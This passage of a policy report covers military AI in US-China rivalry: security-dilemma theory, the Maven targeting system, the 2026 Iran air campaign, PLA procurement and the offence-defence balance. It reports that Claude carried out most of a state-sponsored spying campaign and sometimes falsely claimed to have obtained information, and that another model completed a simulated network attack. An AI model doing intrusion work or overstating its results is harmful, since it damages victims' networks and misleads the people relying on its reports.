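# Military AI and the US-China Security Dilemma: Offensive Capabilities and the Credibility of Restraint

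## What are the security dilemma, strategic stability and signals of restraint?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work once thought to require human intelligence, such as finding a missile launcher in satellite images, suggesting a target to a commander or steering a drone that has lost its radio link. The United States and China are the leading developers of AI, and both are building it into their weapons and command systems. Their leaders also say they want to avoid an unintended war. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Xiao (2025), in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, considers this agreement a valuable precedent. But each government may struggle to believe such assurances while it watches the other's weapons improve. Scholars of international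 politics developed most of the ideas for analyzing this problem during the Cold War, when the weapons in question were tanks, submarines and missiles.

### Why states that want peace still arm

A security dilemma is a situation in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make another less safe, so that both may arm although neither wants to attack. The American political scientist John Herz named the problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (Herz, 1950). He described groups that live side by side with no higher authority over them. Each worries about attack, so it gathers power to escape the power of the others. The others then feel less safe and prepare for the worst, which gives the first group another reason to gather more. Herz thought this circle was as old as human society and saw a world of two blocs with atom bombs as its most extreme form.

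Xiao, a Chinese scholar, sees much of the security dilemma in the current competition over AI. No binding treaty governs the technology. China's industrial plans alarmed Washington, which responded with export controls and investment screening in the name of national security, and Beijing saw those measures as an attempt to contain it.

If the security dilemma were always this severe, states would rarely be at peace. Jervis (1978) asks "Why are we not all dead?" in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, which turned Herz's observation into a theory of when the dilemma is severe and when it barely matters. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states often cannot protect themselves without threatening others. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also raid another country's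 coast, cut off its trade and isolate its colonies, whatever the British intended.

Jervis uses Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. Hunters who work together catch a stag and eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. With weapons, each state does best when both hold back. Its second-best outcome is to arm while the other holds back, its third is an arms race, and its worst is to hold back while the other arms. Though both prefer mutual restraint, each will choose it only if it is confident enough that the other will too.

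How confident a state must be that its rival will hold back depends on how bad the worst outcome is. If the four outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, and *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* is above one half. If being caught unarmed means ruin, and is worth −5 instead of 1, *p* must be above seven-eighths. The numbers are only an illustration, but the shift is what Jervis has in mind when he argues that fear of exploitation drives the dilemma more than anything else. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does before arming.

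If a state would rather arm alone than share in mutual restraint, the game becomes the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in a single round arming is the better choice whatever the rival does. Cooperation is still possible if the game continues indefinitely, because each side can then punish the other for cheating. It is often hard to tell from outside which of the two games a rival thinks it is playing.

### Attack, defence and Jervis's four worlds

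Two variables decide, on Jervis's account, how far one state's safety comes at another's expense.

One is the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending. Jervis splits this into a question about cost and a question about timing. If a dollar of defensive forces offsets more than a dollar of attacking forces, each side can answer the other's build-up with a smaller one, and the arms race slows. If striking first with existing forces gives an advantage, a crisis becomes dangerous even when the long-run arms race is mild, because each side fears that the other will strike first.

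Leaders' beliefs about the balance between offence and defence matter as much as the actual balance. Bismarck's quick, easy victories convinced Europe that attackers had the upper hand. States therefore spent heavily on arms, sought allies in advance and, in 1914, felt they could not let the other side mobilise first. Trenches and machine guns then gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Had the generals known this beforehand, Jervis writes, they would have rushed for their own trenches. War might still have come, but without the panic about striking first.

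The other variable is distinguishability, or how well a rival can tell offensive forces and postures from defensive ones. When the difference is clear, peaceful states can recognise one another, an aggressor gives warning by what it builds, and governments can negotiate a ban on weapons that are mainly useful for attack. Jervis agrees with John Simon, the British foreign secretary during the interwar disarmament talks, that some cases are clear even though the boundary is blurred. A fixed fort cannot invade, for example, and weapons that depend on surprise are almost always for attack. Simon was answering Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the talks, who denied that any such difference existed because a weapon looks offensive or defensive depending on which end of it one is facing. Jervis accepts much of Madariaga's argument, noting that anti-aircraft missiles seem purely defensive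 but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them.

Combining the two variables gives four possible worlds.

| Who has the advantage? | Can a rival tell attack from defence? | What follows, according to Jervis | His examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | No | "Doubly dangerous": peaceful states arm and behave like aggressors, and crises tend to become wars | Europe before 1914, roughly; nuclear rivals with vulnerable missiles aimed at each other |
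| Defender | No | A security dilemma, but a mild one that careful governments can manage | Most of history; single-warhead missiles that are hard to destroy |
| Attacker | Yes | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; weapons purchases give warning | Missile submarines on both sides, if hunting them became easy |
| Defender | Yes | "Doubly stable" | Europe in the 1900s, had its leaders understood their own weapons |

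The nuclear examples show that a technical change can move two countries from one of Jervis's worlds to another even if neither country's goals change. Jervis thought the most dangerous world could return if both superpowers relied on land-based missiles carrying several accurate warheads each, because one such missile can destroy several of the enemy's in their silos. AI could also affect both variables by changing how easily forces can find one another and how much a rival can learn from observing them.

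### When reassurance helps and when it backfires

Suppose one state arms and its neighbour objects. There are two standard ways to explain what is going on, and they recommend opposite policies.

In the spiral model, both states want only to be safe. Each assumes its peaceful intentions are obvious, so it concludes that a rival who objects must be hostile. Jervis's example is the 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, where Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that any country that felt threatened by the treaty should recall the biblical line that the guilty flee when no man pursues. It did not seem to occur to him that the Soviet Union might be afraid. Chinese writing on AI has similar cases. Ding and Jiang (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* (roughly, "The impact of America's AI armament on China-US strategic stability"), cite Jervis and warn of a security dilemma, yet they describe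 American military AI as a bid to preserve hegemony and China's new missiles and electronic-warfare forces as a necessary response to American pressure. They may be right about American motives, but two states that were both only afraid would describe each other the same way.

In the deterrence model, one of the states really is an aggressor, and the danger is that it will think the others are too weak or timid to resist. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the deterrence and spiral models both trace war to governments that choose a policy in the false belief that it will make the other side comply. The mistaken policy is a threat in the spiral model, where it makes a frightened state arm faster, and a concession in the deterrence model, where it leads the aggressor to demand more.

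So the same act can have opposite effects. If a government pulls its missile launchers back from a border, a neighbour that had armed out of fear has less to fear and may slow down, but a neighbour that wants the territory will find it easier to take and may also decide that its opponent has lost its resolve. Jervis illustrates both cases with Germany. France in the 1920s demanded so much security that it may have contributed to the hostility it was guarding against. Britain in the 1930s believed that the First World War had grown out of needless suspicion, so it treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. This policy would have suited an insecure Germany, but it "helped destroy Europe".

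Glaser's reading of Jervis in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) treats the security dilemma as the *rational* foundation of the spiral model, so spirals need not come from misunderstanding. Leaders may understand that the rival is probably harmless and still arm, because they cannot be sure and a mistake would be ruinous. Van Evera's teaching notes, also from MIT OpenCourseWare, reserve the term "spiral model" for conflicts that feed on misperception and treat separately the tragic spirals that come from security competition itself. The distinction matters because talks and officer exchanges can correct misperceptions, but competition between well-informed rivals eases only if something changes the risks each faces.

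### Strategic stability

Nuclear weapons altered those risks. A country with a second-strike capability can absorb a first attack and still retaliate, so an attacker gains nothing by striking first. Jervis describes this as equivalent to an advantage for the defence. Both sides can have such a capability at once, and it was cheap when he wrote, as the United States spent less than one per cent of its national product on deterring a direct attack. Neither side needs to respond to every increase in the other's forces, as long as enough of its own would survive an attack.

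This reverses the usual meanings of attack and defence. Missiles that can only hit cities are defensive in effect, because a government can credibly threaten to use them only in reply to an attack on itself or its closest allies. Missile defences that protect a country's own cities are threatening, because that country could strike without fear of retaliation. Counterforce, meaning attacks on an opponent's nuclear forces and their command systems rather than its cities, is also threatening. Washington and Moscow agreed to limit missile defences partly for this reason.

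Strategic stability is the condition in which neither nuclear power has reason to strike first or to race to build up its forces. The absence of reasons to strike first is called crisis stability, and the absence of reasons to race is called arms-race stability. These correspond to the questions about timing and money that Jervis asks about the offence-defence balance. Crisis stability can exist without arms-race stability. For example, two countries might race to build more submarines, each fleet safe from the other's, and still face little temptation to strike in a crisis.

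American writers tend to stay close to this nuclear core. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, defines the term essentially as first-strike stability, in which potential adversaries feel no pressure to attack before they are attacked. It then broadens the definition slightly to a balance that both countries perceive as stable, so that neither needs to start or escalate a war by accident or out of fear. A state could still choose war if it believed its core interests left it no other course. The essay also links the risks of AI to confidence in retaliation, because a government that is surer of its second strike has less reason to delegate dangerous tasks to machines.

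Chinese scholars also use the term in this sense. Ding and Jiang, drawing on the same American theorists, define crisis stability by the strength of the motive for a pre-emptive nuclear strike, and arms-race stability by whether one side's expansion provokes the other to follow. They also describe a body of Chinese work on "composite" strategic stability. Its proponents treat military forces as only one part of strategic stability, alongside economic interdependence, exchanges between the two peoples, political trust, crisis management and the international environment. Ding and Jiang find this framework loose and observe that nearly everyone who uses it still puts nuclear weapons at the centre. The strand is not purely Chinese, since the works they list include an article by the American scholar Thomas Fingar and Fan Jishe.

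In 2026, the US and Chinese leaders used the phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability". This is closer to the composite sense of strategic stability because it describes a relationship rather than a balance of forces. It can cover trade, summits and hotlines, and a government could endorse it without accepting any limits on missiles, sensors or algorithms. An American strategist who reads it in the narrow sense will look for a commitment about nuclear forces that it does not contain.

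### Threats, assurances and what makes them believable

Governments cannot see one another's intentions, so they rely on signals, which are statements and actions that let a rival infer what a state wants or can do. Restraint means choosing not to build, field or use a capability that would threaten the other side. It is of little use as a signal if the rival cannot observe it or does not believe it.

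Deterrence needs credible assurances, which are promises not to harm the other side, as well as credible threats. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) takes this point from the strategist Thomas Schelling. "If you attack, we will strike" restrains a rival only if the rival also believes the implied promise, "and if you do not, we won't". A government that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to hold back. Jervis's *Deterrence and Perception* adds that a threat's effect depends on how much harm a rival expects and how likely it thinks that harm is, and that the two sides may judge either of these differently.

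Threats and assurances also undermine each other. A force that can find and destroy an opponent's missile launchers makes a threat of attack very believable and a promise never to attack first rather hard to believe.

Cheap talk is a statement that costs nothing to make, such as "We have no aggressive designs." A peaceful government would say this because it is true and an aggressor would say it because it is useful, so it tells the listener almost nothing. A costly signal is an act that a state with other intentions would find too costly to copy. The standard example is mobilising troops. Suppose a government declares that it will fight for a disputed province, and that mobilising would make its rival back down. The province is worth 10 units to a government that is serious and 3 to one that is bluffing. If mobilising costs 5 units, only the serious government will do it, so the rival learns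 that the threat is serious. If mobilising costs 1 unit, a bluffer will do it too, and the rival learns nothing. Mobilising is informative when it costs a bluffer more than the province is worth to it, but costs a serious government less.

Mobilisation shows resolve by preparing an attack, so it makes a threat believable but also undermines any assurance that goes with the threat, as in 1914.

Signals of restraint work by the same logic, except that the country sending the signal usually gives up a capability. Jervis's best example is anti-submarine warfare. A country that wanted to disarm its enemy would need to find the enemy's missile submarines, so it would lose much more by giving up the means to hunt them than a country content with mutual deterrence would. He suggests that the United States might give up some of this capability to reassure Moscow, but he also sees why it would be reluctant.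 American planners wanted the same ships and sensors to protect convoys to Europe in a long conventional war, and a country that knows it would never strike first finds it hard to imagine that anyone could feel threatened by its submarine hunters.

When Khrushchev offered to take his missiles out of Cuba in 1962, he also assured Kennedy that the Soviet Union knew it could not attack the United States successfully. The assurance alone proved little, because a government planning to attack could have said the same thing. Removing the missiles was stronger evidence, because such a government would have wanted to keep them. Even so, an act like this is evidence only about the government that takes it. Jervis lists leaders' inability to bind their successors among the basic obstacles to cooperation, and a capability given up this year may be back in ten years.

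Applied to AI, these ideas yield three independent claims. The first is that AI makes signals of restraint less credible. Satellites can count silos and submarines, but a limit on what software may do is much harder for a rival to see, and a government could reverse it quickly and in secret. The second is that AI deepens the security dilemma, either by favouring the attacker or by making offensive and defensive systems look the same, and so pushes the two countries towards the doubly dangerous world. The third is that AI changes deterrence and arms competition, for instance by threatening second-strike forces or by making each side afraid of falling behind. Some of these changes could be for the better. Lonergan thinks that faster and more autonomous weapons could make threats of punishment more credible and reassurance harder, and that better information about an adversary could make deterrence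 more effective if the algorithms are reliable.

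## How are the two militaries using AI to attack?

Whether AI makes restraint harder to believe depends first on what the two militaries can do with it, and the public evidence is stronger for the United States than for China. The United States has used its main targeting software in a war, and its officials talk freely about the results. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders have to infer its military AI capabilities from doctrine, procurement notices, parades and company advertising. News coverage often fails to distinguish systems that troops already use from those a government is funding and those that are only planned.

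### How Maven turns sensor data into targets

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It is a decision-support system, meaning software that sorts information, proposes targets or suggests courses of action to a human commander. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and engages targets without further human action once activated. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over.

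The fullest public description of the software is CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. A strike passes through roughly five steps:

1. Maven gathers data from satellites, drones, radars and intercepted signals and puts it on one map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources.
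2. Computer-vision models, which have learned from labelled images, search the incoming pictures for objects such as vehicles. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, a yellow outline marks a possible target and a blue one marks friendly forces or a no-strike zone.
3. A person checks the label and decides whether to treat the object as a target.
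4. An algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
5. The user picks one, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through the same sensors.

People decide what to accept and what to hit, but the software has a large say in what they look at.

Since late 2024, Maven has also included a large language model, Anthropic's Claude. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can ask for a list of targets such as radar stations or senior officers, ranked by importance, and get a new list within minutes of a damage report. The Pentagon has since fallen out with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use and is bringing in other companies.

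The main gain from AI is speed. Drew Cukor, the marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the output of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. That comparison doesn't measure accuracy. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. The models have probably improved since.

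Frank Whitworth, who directed the agency that made Maven's image-recognition models, said in March 2026 that the system could produce 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. At that rate, 20 people sharing the checking equally would each have 72 seconds per recommendation. Military staffs need not work that fast, but the calculation shows why critics doubt that human approval will always mean careful review.

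### The air campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The total passed 2,000 within a week and was about 5,500 on 11 March. The White House counted more than 13,000 after 38 days, or about 340 a day. Klare's breakdown of that count includes more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets.

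Officials credit Maven with much of this pace. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it helped the military strike the 13,000 targets (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools had cut hours or days of work to seconds and that humans would always make the final decision to shoot, but DefenseScoop noted that he did not name the tools.

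It is hard to tell how much of the increase came from AI. CSIS describes the first day as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Cooper called the opening assault nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 attack on Iraq, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). If the United States managed about half as much in 2003 without Maven, the tenfold figure cannot describe the total number of targets it could hit. It may describe how many targets a staff of a given size can process. Planners had also drawn up many of the first day's targets before the war, so that day's total is weak evidence that Maven can find and strike new targets in real time.

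The worst known error also came on the first day. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former American officials. The school stood on land that had once belonged to an Iranian naval unit, and the main targeting database still listed the site as military. Some analysts had noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to that database. The order for an overwhelming first assault then left less time to check targets. The Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one.

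Accounts differ on what part software played in the Minab school strike. Officials told Bloomberg that some personnel relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform did carry alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but staff ignored them for "expediency".

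In neither version did an AI system choose the school by itself. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, makes the same point. A commentary in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, blames the Pentagon's process for selecting targets, not the use of AI in it. That seems right about the cause, but the process was under strain partly because leaders wanted to use the speed that the software offered. In October, sources told Bloomberg that Pentagon officials intended to hold back their own findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). Part of the remedy is more automation, as Palantir has added tools that re-check the intelligence behind a target.

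The pace of the strikes has not settled the war either. Nearly nine months after it began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers using the Strait of Hormuz, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The campaign showed that the United States can work through a very long target list in a weaker country, but it is a poor guide to how Maven would perform against China, which is far better able to jam sensors, shoot down drones and attack the networks that carry the data.

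### What the Pentagon is buying and what it only plans

Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a senior official quoted by Harper. In March, Deputy Defence Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a programme of record by the end of September, which would make it a formally approved purchase with its own long-term place in the budget. The Pentagon had raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract from $480 million in 2024 to $1.3 billion in 2025, and it has requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network, in the 2027 financial year.

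Other parts of the expansion are still plans. In November, Harper (2026) reported in *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* that the Coast Guard wants to adopt Maven. The Pentagon also wants its own secure data centres because it cannot train models on classified data in commercial ones. Its request for this programme, called AI Arsenal, was still before Congress in September.

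The policy behind much of this is the AI Acceleration Strategy, a memorandum that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026. In it, he told the armed forces to become "AI-first" and accepted that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than using imperfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that does not fully do what its users intend. He also set up seven "pace-setting" projects. In Swarm Forge, combat units and technology companies work together on new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, to help manage battles from campaign planning to the strike itself. Project Grant is meant to turn deterrence from a fixed posture into continuous pressure with results that commanders can interpret. These descriptions would give Chinese officials little evidence of US restraint.

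The memorandum also gave the Pentagon's AI office authority to obtain data that other parts of the department hold. This authority may matter more than the projects. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that access to data was the main obstacle to using software like Maven to help resupply ammunition and plan daily air sorties. Much of that data sits in individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

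The most widely available of the seven projects is GenAI.mil, a website through which Pentagon staff can use commercial chatbots. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and by September 2026 it also offered models from OpenAI and xAI (Edwards 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Staff presumably use it mostly for office work. Its military importance is indirect, since it gets a very large workforce used to handing tasks to AI.

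Autonomous drones are less far along than targeting software. In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025 to counter China's larger forces, but it fell well short of that number. A newer office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, took over the work, and the Pentagon asked Congress for roughly $55 billion for it in the 2027 financial year. Even if Congress approves the full amount, equipping units will take years.

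The Pentagon's 2026 budget, the first with a separate line for AI and autonomy, is firmer evidence of buying. Tom's Hardware puts the line at $13.4 billion, including $9.4 billion for uncrewed aircraft, $1.7 billion for systems at sea and $1.2 billion for supporting software. The Pentagon also hopes to have hundreds of thousands of small one-way attack drones by 2027 through its $1 billion Drone Dominance programme. Many drones of this kind are steered by a human pilot over a video link, so the number bought does not show how many can choose their own targets.

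### China's intelligentised warfare

China bases its plans on a theory of how war is changing. Writers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, divide modern military development into three overlapping stages. Mechanisation gave armies engines and armour, and informatisation linked their sensors, weapons and headquarters through networks. The third stage is what the PLA calls intelligentised warfare, in which AI is built into every function, from intelligence and command to logistics and weapons. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon.

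The PLA's theory of AI in war is mainly about command. Its writers see war as a contest between whole systems, which one side can win by paralysing the enemy's sensors, communications and headquarters without destroying all its forces. AI would help by finding weak points in the enemy's system and letting commanders decide faster than the enemy can. On the American side, Cooper similarly praised his command's AI tools for helping leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react".

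The best open evidence of what the PLA wants and buys is its procurement paperwork. CSET has published two studies of these documents, which it lists alongside *China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, 2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay on China's rapid push to put AI into its forces.

*China's Military AI Wish List* (February 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, inviting companies to offer things it did not yet have. The PLA asked for tools that fuse data from many sensors and help commanders decide, and for uncrewed vehicles that can operate together. The list resembles the Pentagon's own, and it shows that PLA units are trying to buy AI as well as promoting it in journals.

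The other study covers 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts awarded in the same two years. It found that state-owned defence companies and research institutes still lead, but that newer private companies and civilian universities also win contracts. This fits Beijing's policy of drawing civilian technology into the armed forces. It also makes it harder for Washington to tell China's commercial AI from its military AI, which affects how Americans judge a Chinese technology company that claims to have no ties to the army.

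These procurement notices show the direction and breadth of demand and the range of suppliers. But a request shows only that an office wanted something, and an award shows only that it agreed to pay a supplier. Neither shows that the product arrived, that it worked or that a combat unit trained with it. The PLA does not advertise its most secret purchases, so the notices probably miss the projects that would worry an American planner most, including anything close to nuclear forces. Counting notices can also mislead, since a small software trial and a large weapons order each count as one.

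An earlier CSET review of dozens of Chinese-language journal articles found that some Chinese defence experts thought technical obstacles could keep China from getting the full benefit of military AI. The parade in Beijing in September 2025 included large uncrewed submarines, drones for flying alongside fighter aircraft and four-legged robots, but outsiders can learn little from a parade about how much these machines can do without an operator. There is good evidence of China's intent and purchases, but little public evidence of use. The PLA may have a system as capable as Maven, but nobody outside can identify a campaign in which it worked.

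### Chinese companies that say they can see American forces

The Iran war produced one visible Chinese use of AI, though by private companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence 'exposing' U.S. forces* describes two Hangzhou firms that combine AI with open data such as satellite images, aircraft transponder signals and ship-tracking records.

Before the war began, social media users circulated images attributed to MizarVision, one of the two firms, that showed two American aircraft-carrier groups in transit and the numbers and types of aircraft gathering at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. MizarVision is not part of the military, but it holds a certificate that the PLA requires of its suppliers. It says it can track the transport of American medium-range missiles in Asia "in real time". The other firm, Jing'an Technology, claimed to have located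 more than 100 American warships within days. It also released, and later deleted, what it said was a recording of communications between two B-2 stealth bombers.

American officials and former intelligence analysts doubted that Chinese firms could break into stealth bombers' communications. Other analysts thought the companies were overstating their abilities. They pointed out that the American operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, had surprised Beijing, although MizarVision says it tracked the build-up months ahead. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, suggested that Chinese intelligence was under pressure after such failures and that the companies' boasts were one response.

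The claims about ships are easier to believe than the one about bombers. Carriers are large, commercial satellites photograph them often, and counting aircraft on a runway is a task that image-recognition software does well. But a missile needs the ship's position at the moment it arrives, and a carrier can travel more than 50 kilometres in an hour. A person familiar with MizarVision said that it had no real-time access to American satellite images. Its published work therefore shows that AI can make large deployments hard to hide, which helps anyone planning an attack, but it does not show that anyone could guide a weapon this way.

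### AI in cyber attacks

Attacks on computer networks leave less public trace than air strikes, so the evidence comes mainly from laboratory tests and from companies that watch for misuse. The British government's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from reconnaissance to full control, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-protected target.

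In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations around the world and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained information that was false or already public.

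The attribution rests on Anthropic's own investigation. Outside researchers complained that the company had published too little technical detail for others to check, and China's foreign ministry said it opposed hacking. The campaign was espionage rather than sabotage, but access gained for spying can be used for an attack later, and the owner of a network cannot easily tell which an intruder intends. There is no comparable public account of American AI-enabled hacking, which may mean only that nobody has caught it or chosen to publish it.

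### How each side describes the other

Both governments tend to describe their own systems by their purpose and safeguards, and the other's by what they could do. Cooper's assurance that humans make the final decisions is an American example. In March 2026 Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, responded to the same kind of use by warning against giving algorithms power over life and death and against using AI to violate other countries' sovereignty. He said that the future in the film *The Terminator* could become real. PLA writers present intelligentised warfare as a change in the nature of war that China must keep up with, much as Ding and Jiang present China's new weapons as a necessary response to American pressure.

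American descriptions of China follow the same pattern. Pentagon reports to Congress say that the PLA wants to use AI to find weaknesses in the American military's network of forces and strike them precisely. Maven has a similar purpose, but Feinberg's memorandum, as quoted in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), presents it as a way to "detect, deter, and dominate our adversaries". Chinese readers are likely to pay more attention to "dominate" than to "deter".

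The reaction to MizarVision shows that doubtful evidence can still increase fear. American officials and analysts disagreed about whether such firms posed a real threat, but the House Select Committee on China said that companies tied to the Communist Party were turning AI into "a battlefield surveillance tool against America" and called the threat "imminent". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, pointed out that Beijing can benefit from such companies while denying responsibility for them. A Chinese denial is therefore hard to believe, even when a company has acted on its own to win customers.

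## Does AI favour attackers, and can a rival tell attack from defence?

AI will deepen the security dilemma most if it makes attack easier than defence and if a rival cannot tell which of the two a system is for. Jervis wrote mainly about armies that wanted territory. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) points out that an offence-defence balance exists only for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of opponents. A technology could help a navy sink ships without helping an army hold a beach. For the United States and China, the objectives that matter most are seizing or protecting Taiwan, destroying each other's ships and bases, and breaking into each other's networks. AI could favour attackers in some of these and defenders in others.

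### Cheap attempts and slow defences

Much of the case that AI favours attack is about cost. An attacker can fail many times as long as it succeeds once, so cheaper attempts help it. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, apply this to weapons research at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Their example is code-breaking, where anyone can easily check whether a proposed method works. Six experts, each earning $20,000 a month, might produce one promising idea a year for about a million dollars. They estimate that AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. Even if each idea is much worse than the experts', the search may be worth running. They think the same economics apply to designing explosive charges and finding submarines.

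Defences change more slowly. The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. If an adversary's software found a weakness in the design, the navy might be unable to fix it for decades.

So far this is a warning about what could happen. Generous and colleagues know of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, though they add that a government would keep such a breakthrough secret. They also want the nuclear laboratories to run such searches on a large scale, so their institution would benefit from the alarm. A defender can also use the same tools to search its own systems for weaknesses.

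AI also makes precision weapons cheaper. A drone that can recognise a vehicle through its camera depends less on an expensive guidance system or an unbroken link to a pilot, and a factory can copy the software at almost no cost. The attacker chooses when and where to send such drones, while the defender has to protect everything worth hitting. Software such as Maven speeds up targeting. A staff that can process a thousand targets in a day can open a war with a much larger attack, which makes striking first more valuable.

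### Surprise, and the wars in Ukraine and the Gulf

AI may also help the defender by taking away surprise, one of the attacker's main advantages. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of an invasion, the defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops along the whole front while the attacker concentrates on a few points. They illustrate this with the Normandy landings, where Allied deception kept German forces dispersed among many plausible beaches. Software that searches satellite and drone pictures for massing vehicles makes that kind of deception harder. A Chinese fleet invading Taiwan would have to load in ports that commercial satellites photograph, then cross a strait about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest.

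The war in Ukraine supports this argument. Both armies use small drones to watch the front so closely that troops and armoured vehicles often come under attack while still gathering for an assault, and both have struggled to advance. But the war has also shown how cheaply a country can destroy targets far behind the front. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled small drones into Russia in lorries and hit bombers on several airfields, including one more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Russia has launched hundreds of long-range drones at Ukraine in a single night, and although Ukraine has stopped most of them, the rest have done serious damage.

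AI explains only part of this. Human pilots steer many of the short-range drones by video, and many of the long-range ones fly to fixed coordinates. AI has helped most in the final stretch, when it can keep a drone on its target after jamming has cut its link to the pilot. The war in Ukraine is therefore better evidence about cheap drones than about AI, although AI is likely to strengthen the same effects.

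In the Gulf, too, each side found it easier to hit the other than to protect itself, and the American air campaign did not stop Iran's attacks on American forces and tankers.

On this evidence, cheap drones and AI make it harder to take ground and easier to destroy valuable targets at a distance. That should make an invasion of Taiwan less attractive. But the same technologies also put American carriers and bases, and Chinese ports and airfields, at greater risk. A commander whose best forces are vulnerable has a reason to use them early.

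### How the balance can reverse as both sides invest

The balance can also change as two rivals put more into the same technology. Garfinkel and Dafoe show this with zero-days, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, and that attacker and defender search for them independently. Measure effort so that one unit finds one flaw on average, and let *A* be the attacker's effort and *D* the defender's. As long as neither exceeds *N*, the attacker can expect to hold *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N* zero-days. This is the number of flaws it finds, multiplied by the share that the defender has missed. With ten flaws and equal effort, the results are:

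| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender misses | Zero-days the attacker holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

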